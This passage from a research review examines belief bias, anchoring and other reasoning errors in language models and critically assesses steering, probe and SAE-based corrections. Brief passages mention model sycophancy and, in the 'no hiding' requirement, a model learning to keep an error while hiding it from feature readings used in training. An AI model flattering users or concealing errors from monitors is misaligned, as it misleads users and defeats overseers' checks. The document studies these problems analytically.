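When the conclusion was believable, validity made no difference to whether people accepted the argument. In a later experiment, 32 students accepted 67 percent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, even though the instructions stressed answering yes only if the conclusion followed logically. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, discusses two explanations. People may check the logic only when they find a conclusion unbelievable, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily.

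Belief bias is a good test of whether changing a model's internal features can correct a reasoning error, because a program can check whether each argument is valid, and researchers can vary validity and believability separately. Sycophancy and the preference for polished writing are harder to test because the answers can rarely be checked this way, and researchers can rarely vary an answer's correctness separately from its agreeableness or polish.

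Language models also let believability affect their judgments of validity, though the best ones rarely do. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Llama 3.2 3B was right 82 percent of the time when logic and believability agreed, and 35 percent when they conflicted. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other strong models, the gap was under two percentage points. Attempts to correct the error by steering have used smaller open models, which make it more often.

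### How validity and believability overlap inside a model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause of this error in the activations of ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In separate tasks, each model judged whether a syllogism was "valid" or "invalid" and whether a single statement, such as "Some dogs are cats", was "true" or "false".

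The researchers measured the error as a content effect, which is how much more often a model accepts believable conclusions than unbelievable ones, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. On this measure, the 24 students would score 0.65. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.348 when it answered immediately and 0.096 when it first reasoned step by step. All the arguments used real words, so a model couldn't get a positive score just by reasoning better about familiar words than made-up ones.

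Bertolazzi and colleagues took the model's activations just before each answer and grouped them by the answer it gave, whether or not that answer was right. At each layer, they subtracted the mean activation for "invalid" answers from the mean for "valid" answers to get a validity direction, and the mean for "false" from the mean for "true" to get a plausibility direction. Steering along either direction could reverse nearly all the model's answers on the matching task in late layers, but almost none in early layers.

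In the layers where steering worked, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models the researchers studied most closely. They also found directions for two unrelated judgments, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. The similarity of these directions to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap doesn't arise simply because both tasks have two possible answers.

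Models with more overlap between the directions tended to make larger errors. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a similarity 0.1 higher was associated with a content effect about 0.056 higher, after controlling for whether the model reasoned first. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.101. Overlap also can't explain why step-by-step reasoning helps, because reasoning greatly reduced the error without significantly changing the similarity between the directions.

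The researchers then used the plausibility direction to steer the models' judgments of validity. Adding it changed answers from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it did the opposite. In nine of the ten models, steering at one layer was enough to reverse more than three quarters of the answers. The validity direction could also change whether models judged a statement to be true.

The two directions are therefore partly interchangeable, but this doesn't prove that the model confuses the two ideas. Both are taken from just before the model writes "valid" or "true", so both may include a general push towards an approving word. In other tasks, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that part of a steering effect stayed tied to the answer word itself even after the experimenters changed what the words stood for. Bertolazzi and colleagues used the same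 answer words throughout, so neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would make a stricter test.

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises a 2025 study that traced how models work through a syllogism in three stages. The study found that separate attention heads carrying beliefs can contaminate this process.

### The correcting vector

A simplified example shows how overlapping directions produce the error. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first for how believable the conclusion is and the second for logical form. The plausibility direction is (1, 0) and the validity direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. The model answers "valid" if the reading along the validity direction, which is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, is above zero.

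| Argument | Activation | Reading, unchanged | Believability ablated | Correcting vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Valid, unbelievable | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Invalid, believable | (2, −1) | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | (−2, −1) | −2.0 | −0.8 | −1.4 |

The unchanged model gets both conflicting cases wrong. Ablating believability, which sets the first number to zero, corrects both.

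Bertolazzi and colleagues used a different correction. They averaged the activations on all the validity prompts and subtracted the average on all the true-or-false prompts. The resulting vector points from judging a statement's truth towards judging an argument's validity. They added 1.5 times this vector whenever the model judged validity. In the example, if the activations average (0, 0) for arguments and (2, −2) for single statements, the vector is (−2, 2), and adding 1.5 times that raises every reading by 0.6.

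This corrects the judgment of the valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion but not of the invalid one with the believable conclusion. Adding the same vector to every activation cannot change the differences between them at that layer. If the correction separates form from believability, the separation must happen in later layers, through different responses to the shifted activations. The researchers applied the correction at layer 43 of 64 in Qwen2.5 32B, so later layers could do this, but they did not trace what happened in those layers.

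| | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, unchanged | 81.6 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, steered | 82.2 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning step by step | 94.6 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3 14B, unchanged | 86.5 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3 14B, steered | 96.7 | 0.043 |

Steering removed most of Qwen2.5's bias but hardly any of its errors. The model still misjudged 18 percent of the arguments, though its mistakes now had little to do with believability. Steering improved Qwen3's accuracy much more, but the paper's main table lists 96.70 percent both for steered Qwen3 and for Qwen3 reasoning step by step, while the appendix lists 98.47 percent for step-by-step reasoning. One of the figures may be a copying error. The researchers also chose which layer to steer by comparing results across layers, apparently on the test questions, which would make the results look somewhat better than they should.

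*Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) reports that ablating the believability direction raised Qwen3's accuracy on a controlled set of syllogisms to 100 percent and eliminated its content effect, but only when the direction came from the same kind of syllogisms as the test. Ablation did nothing for Llama 2, which answered "no" to every argument and so had no ability for ablation to recover.

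### Steering by the same amount or according to the argument

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) computed a steering vector by taking the model's average activation when it judged validity correctly and subtracting its average activation when believability had misled it. They tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 2,400 syllogisms. Static steering added the same multiple of the vector to the activations for every argument.

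In the table, the content effect is in percentage points. It also includes differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so it isn't comparable with Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure.

| Static steering | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 |

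For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, no multiple of the vector between −3 and 3 gave a better balance of accuracy and content effect than leaving the model unchanged. Negative multiples generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and positive ones improved it on invalid arguments. The vector therefore seems to have mainly changed how readily a model answered "valid", much as the constant shift does in the two-number example. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best multiple was negative, which moved the activations towards those seen when the model made mistakes.

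The researchers therefore chose whether to add or subtract the vector separately for each argument. Their method, K-CAST, stores the model's activations on training arguments, along with whether each argument is valid. For a new argument, it finds the most similar stored activations, then subtracts the vector if most of them came from valid arguments and adds it otherwise. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8 to 92.6 percent and cut its content effect from 17.5 to 4.0 points. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy stayed at 85.3 percent, while its content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2 points.

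The classifier's vote predicts whether the argument is valid, and the steering pushes the model towards that prediction, so much of Llama's improvement may come from the classifier rather than from better reasoning. Valentino and colleagues compared K-CAST with the unsteered model but not with the vote alone. A more favourable reading is that Llama's activations contain information about validity that its answers don't reflect. But the training and test arguments came from the same list of logical forms, so the classifier could also succeed by recognising a familiar form.

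Static steering had modest side effects on ordinary text. In English, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, 4 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and 9 percent for Gemma 2 9B. The effects on other reasoning were mixed. On ProntoQA, a test of deductions from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 53.6 percent for Llama and from 53.6 to 56.4 percent for Qwen, but fell from 62.2 to 52.2 percent for Gemma.

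### Steering towards the abstract form

Replacing an argument's content with letters, so that "All flowers need water" becomes "All X need Y", removes its believability. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) trained small networks called Abstractors to predict what a model's activation would have been if it had read the version with letters.

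1. The researchers ran 2,780 English syllogisms and their abstract versions through each model. They chose five or six neighbouring layers, mostly near the middle, where activations for valid and invalid abstract arguments differed most.
2. They trained one Abstractor per layer. Given the activation at the end of an ordinary argument, it predicts the direction and length of a matching abstract activation. Training pulls the prediction towards an abstract argument of the same validity that the model judged correctly, and away from one of the opposite validity.
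3. In use, the model reads each argument twice. The first reading supplies the activation that the Abstractor needs. During the second, the method blends the Abstractor's prediction into the activations, more strongly towards the end of the argument.

If the blend is 40 percent prediction, an activation of (2, 1) and a prediction of (0, 3) give 0.6 × (2, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 3) = (1.2, 1.8). Unlike adding a fixed vector, blending changes each argument's activation by a different amount, so it can directly reduce the differences due to believability.

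Maraia and colleagues scored models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the gap between cases where logic and believability agree and cases where they conflict. A model with 80 percent accuracy and a gap of 25 points would score 60. Averaged over six models, the score rose from 58.1 to 97.0. The researchers compared other methods on three of the models, using part of the data:

| Score | Steering | Fine-tuning | Step-by-step reasoning |
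|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.3 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.8 | 88.1 | 34.3 |

Steering did about as well as fine-tuning, without changing the model's own weights. Steering with Abstractors trained only on English also raised the average score in other languages, from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used ones, including Chinese and Russian, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

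The steered models scored 4 to 17 percent higher on ordinary English arguments than the unsteered models did on the abstract ones. If the method only removed the distraction of content, the steered models should at most roughly match that abstract score. Maraia and colleagues suggest that the Abstractors also reduce noise. Another explanation is that the Abstractors learned to classify arguments themselves, because they were trained using the correct answers. Part of the gain may then come from an added classifier, as with K-CAST.

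Suppressing content lowers accuracy on questions that depend on it. On a broad exam benchmark, accuracy in factual subjects such as geography and biology fell sharply as steering grew stronger. Accuracy in formal logic and abstract algebra generally fell less, but the researchers report no overall improvement in those subjects. An operator would need to turn the correction on for logic problems and off for most other questions.

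### Whether preference training is to blame

These three steering studies tested finished chat models without comparing them to versions from before preference training. Their results can therefore locate a source of the error inside a model but can't show which stage of training introduced it. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the error comes from the training text. Valid arguments in ordinary writing usually have true premises, so a model may see too few valid arguments with false premises to learn the difference between validity and truth. This would fit Itzhak and colleagues' finding that belief bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the tuning data, though the bias grew after tuning in several models.

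Preference training could still add to the problem. A rater who reasons like the students in Evans and colleagues' experiment would often prefer a response that calls an invalid argument valid when its conclusion is believable. None of the three studies examined a reward model. Having one score correct and incorrect verdicts on all four kinds of argument would show whether it has the same bias.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) ran the same questions through public versions of several open models from successive training stages. It found that the final stage of reinforcement learning made their answers more susceptible to cues in the prompt. The same procedure could measure belief bias before and after preference training.

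### From syllogisms to ordinary argument

Methods that work on syllogisms have not worked reliably on more ordinary arguments. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* also tested a version of K-CAST on identifying fallacies, and every variant made both Qwen3 and Llama 2 less accurate. The condition for steering was met on 98 percent of tokens, so it hardly distinguished between cases.

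Believability is often useful evidence outside a logic test. If readers know a conclusion is false, the argument must have a false premise or an invalid form, so they are right to distrust it. They err only if they assume the form is invalid. Someone who asks a model whether an argument is any good probably wants to know about both its premises and its form, and a correction that suppresses the influence of content could leave a false premise undetected.

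Formal validity can also be the wrong standard. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested seven open models on 200 short arguments, including some where formal logic and everyday judgment disagree. People normally infer "you may have cake" from "you may have cake or fruit", but this inference is invalid in standard formal logic. Conversely, people reject the step from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie", although it is valid in standard logic.

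Models trained for extended reasoning did almost perfectly where formal logic and everyday judgement agreed, but tended to follow formal logic where they conflicted. An instruction to judge arguments as people naturally do helped only partly. The labels for everyday judgement came from the logic and linguistics literature, not from a survey, so they may not match what most people would say about every example. Where the two standards conflict, steering a model further towards logical form would probably make its answers worse.

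## Anchoring, framing and other errors of judgment

A program can check whether an argument is valid, but it can't say what share of a budget a manager should spend on advertising. Researchers can still detect errors in such judgments by changing a detail that should make no difference and seeing whether the answer changes. Psychologists have studied three well-known errors this way:

- Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. In an experiment that Valencia-Clavijo (2025) repeats with language models in *Anchors in the Machine*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a number from a wheel of fortune. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, then asked for an estimate. The median was 25 percent for people who saw 10, and 45 percent for people who saw 65.
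- Framing effects come from wording alone. A patient agrees to an operation with a 90 percent survival rate, but refuses it when the surgeon speaks of a 10 percent death rate.
- The sunk cost error is carrying on with something because of what one has already spent. Suppose a company has spent $9 million on a product that needs another $1 million and will earn only $600,000. Finishing it loses $400,000 however much the company has spent so far, so a manager who finishes it to avoid wasting the $9 million makes the error.

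Language models often make errors of this kind. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024) tested 20 models for 30 errors and found each one in at least some of the models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper et al., 2025) tested 45 models for eight errors, including anchoring and framing, and found that the models' answers fitted the error in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases.

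Raters can't easily spot an anchored estimate, because the error only shows when someone compares answers to prompts containing different numbers, and both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt. Raters might even prefer the anchored estimate, since someone who has just read the number 65 may find an estimate of 45 percent more plausible than the true figure of 28 percent. Preference training could strengthen anchoring in this way, though this is only a conjecture.

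### Where anchoring arises in the network

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. In one, the model reads that a slot machine stopped on 114 and is then asked how much a pelican weighs. Depending on the model, between 22 and 61 percent of the questions showed clear anchoring, with the lowest rates in two reasoning models.

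They then examined ten of these questions in Llama 3.1 8B by disturbing activations and restoring them one at a time, much as Yahia and colleagues did for stereotypes. Restoring the activations at the anchor, or at the words "higher" and "lower", mattered only before the middle layers. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow. But the number's influence may already have spread to other words by the middle layers, so the result may show where the model processes the anchor rather than where the anchor distorts its answer.

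Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the effect through the connections between a network's components. They used 100 multiple-choice questions, and paired each anchored prompt with a control in which a string of Xs replaced the number. For each prompt they calculated

m = score of the correct option − score of the option equal to the anchor

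and ranked the connections by their estimated influence on m. They then gave the top connections their activity from the control prompt and everything else its activity from the anchored prompt. If the right connections are at the top of the list, m should return to its control value.

The best ranking of connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a measure of how early and fully this happened, where 1 is perfect, while rankings of whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. The anchor's influence therefore seems to depend on how information passes between components, so switching off a few "anchoring components" might not remove it. The important connections started in earlier layers in Llama and in middle to late layers in Qwen. Within each model, the layers involved were almost the same for high and low anchors. The Llama finding partly agrees with the result from 2025. Because the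 two models differ, a correction that works at one depth in Llama may need to be applied at a different depth in Qwen.

Valencia-Clavijo removed parts of the prompt in every combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to the answer. Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges that this method can't locate the error inside a model.

### Whether biased users bring out the error

If a model picks up its users' errors, it should make the same errors as the user it is talking to. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested this on eight models and nine errors, including anchoring and framing but not sunk cost. Each model answered the same questions with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message that displayed one of the nine errors. The table gives average error scores for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

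| Average error score | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Six of the eight models scored higher after a biased message than with no message. Most of the increase came from having an earlier message of any kind. In five models, including Llama and GPT-4o, a biased message led to significantly lower scores than a neutral one. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an obvious error in the user's message triggers resistance learned in training, but they didn't test this.

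Unlike with sycophancy, the models did not pick up the particular errors in users' messages. A message that displayed anchoring, for example, was no more likely to bring out anchoring than to bring out another error. The messages had almost no effect on anchoring, and only the planning fallacy, which is excessive optimism about time and cost, rose consistently in every model.

The scores don't reflect the direction of an error, so a model that errs in the opposite way from people counts as equally biased. An earlier message may therefore have made some models more erratic rather than more prone to human errors.

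### Four families of error in CogBias

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to follow errors of judgment from the model's answers to its activations and then correct them. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on four families of error, using one existing benchmark for each:

- Judgment errors include anchoring, sunk cost and neglect of how common something is to begin with. The models answered Malberg and colleagues' questions with and without a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.
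- Information-processing errors occur when the form of information changes a judgment, as in framing. The models chose the better of two AI answers, then chose again with the order reversed.
- Social and belief errors include confirmation bias and overconfidence. The models answered questions about people from different groups, where the right answer was that nobody could tell.
- Response errors include sycophancy and wordiness, which the researchers attribute to training methods such as RLHF. The models answered opinion questions with the options in different orders.

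| Baseline result | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment: average shift caused by the trigger (points) | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Information processing: choices that depended on order (%) | 30.0 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| Social: correct answers to ambiguous questions (%) | 90.6 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| Response: first option chosen (%; chance is 36.8) | 79.0 | 77.1 | 77.6 |

The tests are much narrower than the families they represent. The information-processing test covers only the order of two answers, and the framing questions are in the judgment benchmark instead. The social test measures stereotyping, not overconfidence. The response test measures only a preference for the first option, so correcting that preference wouldn't show that the same method can correct sycophancy.

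The judgment figures average over 30 kinds of error, so upward and downward shifts partly cancel. The standard for what counts as an error is also doubtful. In one pair of prompts, a manager estimates the chance that a new cleaning product will succeed. The version with the trigger adds that a competitor's similar product has just succeeded. Huang and colleagues count any change of more than ten points as an error, but the competitor's success is some evidence that people want such products, so a somewhat higher estimate may be reasonable.

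### Probes that detected the instruction

Huang and colleagues looked for these errors inside Llama and Qwen by training probes to distinguish activations for biased prompts from activations for control prompts. The control prompts included an extra instruction, such as to think carefully and consider only objective facts. The probes averaged above 99 percent accuracy in all four families. At layer 40, they scored 100 percent on each of the 30 kinds of judgment error.

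This success was suspicious because accuracy was already above 99 percent in the earliest layer, where a network has barely begun to process the words. Such different errors should also vary in how easy they are to detect. The researchers concluded that the probes had learned to recognise the extra instruction.

Huang and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompts so that both versions began with guidance about the same mental shortcut and ended with the same task. For judgment errors, one version said that such shortcuts usually give reasonable answers, and the other said they can lead to systematic errors. The new probes averaged 99.8 percent for judgment errors, 98.2 for information processing errors, 93.9 for social errors and 99.2 for response errors. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the models represent the biases themselves.

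Both new prompts contain an instruction, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the probe only detects whether an instruction is present. But the prompts differ only in what the instruction advises, so a probe can score 100 percent by telling approval of a shortcut from disapproval, whether or not the model goes on to make an error. The advice for judgment errors also doesn't match some of those errors. It concerns whether past examples predict future performance, which has little to do with irrelevant numbers or money already spent.

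The researchers say near-perfect accuracy in early layers suggests that a probe is detecting a superficial cue, and by that standard the new probes also look suspicious. If the judgment probes' average accuracy of 99.8 percent covers all 80 layers, even the earliest layers must have reached at least 84 percent. Llama's best probe for social errors was at layer 2.

The results varied much more when the researchers applied the probes while the models were writing their answers. For Llama, the AUROC was 1.00 for social errors and 0.85 for judgment errors, but only 0.52 for response errors, which is close to chance. Even the high values show only that the advice still affects the activations while the model answers.

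A better test would leave out the advice and compare cases where the trigger changed the model's answer with cases where it didn't. Valentino and colleagues built their steering vector for belief bias roughly this way.

### What steering achieved and what it cost

To steer the models, Huang and colleagues computed the mean difference between activations for the two kinds of advice and subtracted it at every token. They tried three layers and 31 strengths (α) from 0 to 3 in each model, with 100 examples per family. At the best settings, the share of answers they classified as biased fell by 26 to 32 percent.

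They then measured the side effects on 25 other benchmarks. Llama lost less than one point on average, while Qwen lost up to 19. The paper's abstract presents these losses together with the 26 to 32 percent reduction, but the table shows that the losses and the reduction were measured at different strengths.

| | Best setting for reducing errors | Strength in the ability tests | Reduction in errors at that strength (%) | Average change on 25 benchmarks (points) |
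|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgment | layer 15, α = 2.6 | 0.1 | 6.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama, information processing | layer 10, α = 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama, social | layer 15, α = 1.7 | 0.1 | 8.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama, response | layer 15, α = 1.6 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgment | layer 0, α = 3.0 | 2.2 | 13.5 | −19.0 |
| Qwen, information processing | layer 0, α = 3.0 | 1.8 | 12.8 | −10.8 |
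| Qwen, social | layer 10, α = 0.4 | 0.1 | 14.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | layer 10, α = 0.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 | −1.1 |

In Llama, then, the harmless steering reduced errors by only 5 to 9 percent. The larger reduction came from steering 16 to 30 times as strong, and the benchmarks don't show how that affected the model's abilities. An earlier trial with ten very easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, suggests that the damage could be severe. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 6.7 percent at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above.

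Qwen's losses on some benchmarks were larger than its averages suggest. Steering against judgment errors lowered its score on a medical exam by 50.5 points. On some of the 25 benchmarks, scores could hardly fall. Llama, for example, scored 0.5 percent on one of them before any steering, and Huang and colleagues think the likely cause was a fault in the prompt or the scoring.

Llama answered 89.6 percent of the ambiguous social questions correctly in the baseline test, but its error score for social questions started at 54 percent in the early steering trial. The steering prompts included the new guidance to trust a shortcut, which may explain the difference. If so, subtracting the direction may partly have cancelled that guidance instead of correcting an error the model makes without it.

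### When a random direction works as well

Huang and colleagues ran three controls, and the results of all three count against the idea that they had corrected a specific feature. They steered with 100 random directions of the same length as the learned one, directions perpendicular to it, and directions learned from a different family of error. The table shows the change in error score for learned and random directions at a steering strength of 1.5.

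| Change in error score (points) | Learned direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgment | −12.1 | −11.1 |
| Llama, information processing | −11.6 | −8.7 |
| Llama, social | −11.8 | −10.0 |
| Llama, response | −13.0 | −14.5 |
| Qwen, judgment | −12.0 | −12.3 |
| Qwen, information processing | −11.7 | −10.0 |
| Qwen, social | −11.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen, response | −12.0 | −12.2 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three cases. The perpendicular directions gave similar results. The researchers report that the learned directions reduced errors by 1.6 percent more overall and describe this advantage as systematic. The table's figures give a smaller average gap of about 0.7 points, so random directions produced about 94 percent of the effect.

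Directions also worked nearly as well outside their own family of errors, lowering the error score by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.14 within it. Steering against judgment errors therefore reduced the habit of choosing the first option about as much as steering against that habit directly.

A general disturbance can lower these scores without improving the model's judgment. In the order test, a model counts as biased if it picks the first answer in both orders. A model that chooses at random does this 25 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 56 percent for Llama. A model so damaged that it gives the same answer to every question would score zero for anchoring, because an anchor can't change its answer.

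Huang and colleagues conclude that errors fall across a "broad basin" of activity, where any sufficiently large change reduces them, rather than along isolated directions. They still think the learned directions capture something meaningful about bias. They also argue for a broad region on the grounds that the directions for Llama and Qwen are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.01, yet steering reduced errors at similar rates in both. But separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so their directions would probably be nearly perpendicular even if both models represented an error in the same way. Steering would also probably reduce errors at similar rates if it simply disrupted both models.

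The learned directions may still have a specific effect that the controls missed. Each comparison used only 50 examples per family, too few to detect a small advantage, and a strength of 1.5, about four to five times the strength that worked best against social and response errors in Qwen. Steering at a strength of only 0.1 reduced those errors by about 15 percent, with little loss elsewhere. This is the paper's most promising result, and a control at the same strength would show whether the direction was responsible. In the sycophancy experiments by Buchan and by Sun, Jun and colleagues, random directions or features had much weaker effects than the chosen ones, so some directions evidently do more than disturb the model.

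### Deep and shallow errors

Huang and colleagues divide the four families of errors into two groups. They describe judgment and information-processing errors as deep, like the automatic shortcuts of human thought, because corrective advice in the prompt did little to reduce them and correcting them took strong steering in early layers. They consider social and response errors shallower and shaped by alignment training, and both advice and gentler steering reduced these. If this is right, preference training would be a more likely cause of the shallow errors than of anchoring or sunk cost.

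The steering results don't clearly support this division. In Llama, steering worked best at the same layer for judgment errors as for social and response errors. Only Qwen showed a sharp split, and its steering strengths are hard to compare because they apply at different layers, where activations differ in size. Each family of errors also had its own test and scoring. Since random directions worked about as well as learned ones, the strength needed may reflect how easily steering disrupts each test's answers rather than how deep the error lies.

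Corrective instructions greatly reduced the preference for the first option but made judgment errors slightly worse on average. Among the judgment questions, they raised accuracy by 6.6 points on framing but lowered it by 21 points on choices between rewards now and later. Framing therefore behaved more like one of the supposedly shallow errors.

Even a clear division wouldn't show which stage of training caused which errors. All three models had finished training, and the researchers had assigned response errors to RLHF before running any experiments. In an appendix, they suggest that the preference for the first option may come from learning to predict the next word, and so from pretraining. They also suggest that safety training explains why the models show so little stereotyping, which would mean that training after pretraining reduced this error instead of causing it. They acknowledge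 that only models trained in different ways could settle this.

There is some evidence that language models show anchoring before instruction tuning. Valencia-Clavijo tested six small models at that stage and found mostly positive anchoring effects. Estimates were typically about 7 points higher after a high anchor than after a low one, compared with a 20-point difference in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. These models had learned to anchor without any reward from raters, which is consistent with the evidence that many such tendencies come from pretraining.

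Later training can still change how strong the error is. Owusu and colleagues measured how far an anchor moved the average answer, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest options.

| Shift towards the anchor (%) | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, low anchor | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, high anchor | 13.4 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, low anchor | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, high anchor | 4.2 | 2.3 |

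Anchoring was stronger after tuning in three of the four comparisons. Tuning left the important connections in roughly the same layers but changed which ones mattered most, so a correction designed for a pretrained model might miss some important connections in the tuned version. These comparisons can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training, and neither can the comparison of Llama versions on moral advice.

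## How reliably a feature change does what it is meant to do

In the CogBias experiments, steering a model in random directions lowered its error scores about as much as steering it in the directions learned for each error. A lower score is therefore not enough to show that a feature change has corrected an error. That claim has to meet five requirements:

1. Tracking: the feature responds to the error itself, not to the wording that often comes with it. A sycophancy feature should be active when a model endorses a false claim in flat, unfriendly prose, and inactive when it warmly confirms a true one.
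2. Control: random or unrelated directions, applied with the same strength, do clearly less.
3. Specificity: correct behaviour that resembles the error survives, such as agreeing with a user who is right.
4. Persistence: the effect lasts through long answers and carries over to subjects and prompts that the researchers did not use to find the feature.
5. No hiding: if training penalises the feature, the model stops making the error. It does not learn to make the same error with the feature inactive.

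The table applies these requirements to eight of the corrections described so far. "Not tested" means that the researchers reported no such test.

| Correction | Tracking | Control | Specificity | Persistence | No hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papadatos and Freedman: probe penalty on agreement | 94% of held-out cases | Not tested | Not tested | Main test covered only poems | Not tested |
| O'Brien and colleagues: fine-tuning a few neurons | Doubtful | Not tested | Not tested | Failed on political questions | Not tested |
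| Sun, Jun and colleagues: addressee features | Tracks being addressed, not the error | Passed | Exam accuracy held; correct agreement not tested | Held on several benchmarks | Not tested |
| Buchan: steering against agreement | Partial | Passed on the topics tried | Lost some correct agreement | More harm under a neutral prompt | Not tested |
| SteerRM: removing formatting features | Good, with some overlap with code | Not tested | Lost about one point | Features transferred poorly between reward models | Not tested |
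| Valentino and colleagues: steering against belief bias | Partial | Not tested against the classifier alone | Mixed effects on other reasoning | A version failed on everyday fallacies | Not tested |
| CogBias: four families of error | Doubtful | Failed | Held only at weak settings | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prasad and colleagues: probes as rewards | Missed 44% of hallucinations | Beat the model's own grading | Benchmarks barely changed | Most of the effect needs the probes running | Passed for 360 steps |

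Only three of the eight studies compared their changes with changes to random directions or features, and in CogBias the chosen changes did no better than the random ones. Only Prasad and colleagues trained a model against the feature readings. A model may learn to hide an error from those readings if a developer uses the feature in a reward, but this is not a concern when the feature is only used to steer a finished model.

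### What a feature's label leaves out

Researchers usually name an SAE feature after reading the passages in which it is most active. Those passages show what the feature responds to, but not which similar passages it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten passages similar to 15 that activated a feature, then counted how many of the new passages also activated it. A watermelon feature that activates on seven of ten new passages about watermelons has a sensitivity of 0.7.

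In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the features tested responded well to new passages that imitated their known examples. But of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. In a blind check, people rated 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its known examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine examples, so poor imitations don't explain the failures.

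Those 82 features are only 6 percent of the total, but the test probably excluded the kind of features that matter for reasoning errors. It used snippets of about 21 tokens and dropped any feature that stayed active on fewer than 90 percent of its shortened examples. Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user said, which rarely fits in a snippet that short.

A larger dictionary may make the problem worse, since average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive where a narrower one, such as one for algebra, is active. If this happened with sycophancy, setting the general feature to zero would not affect the cases that narrower features cover.

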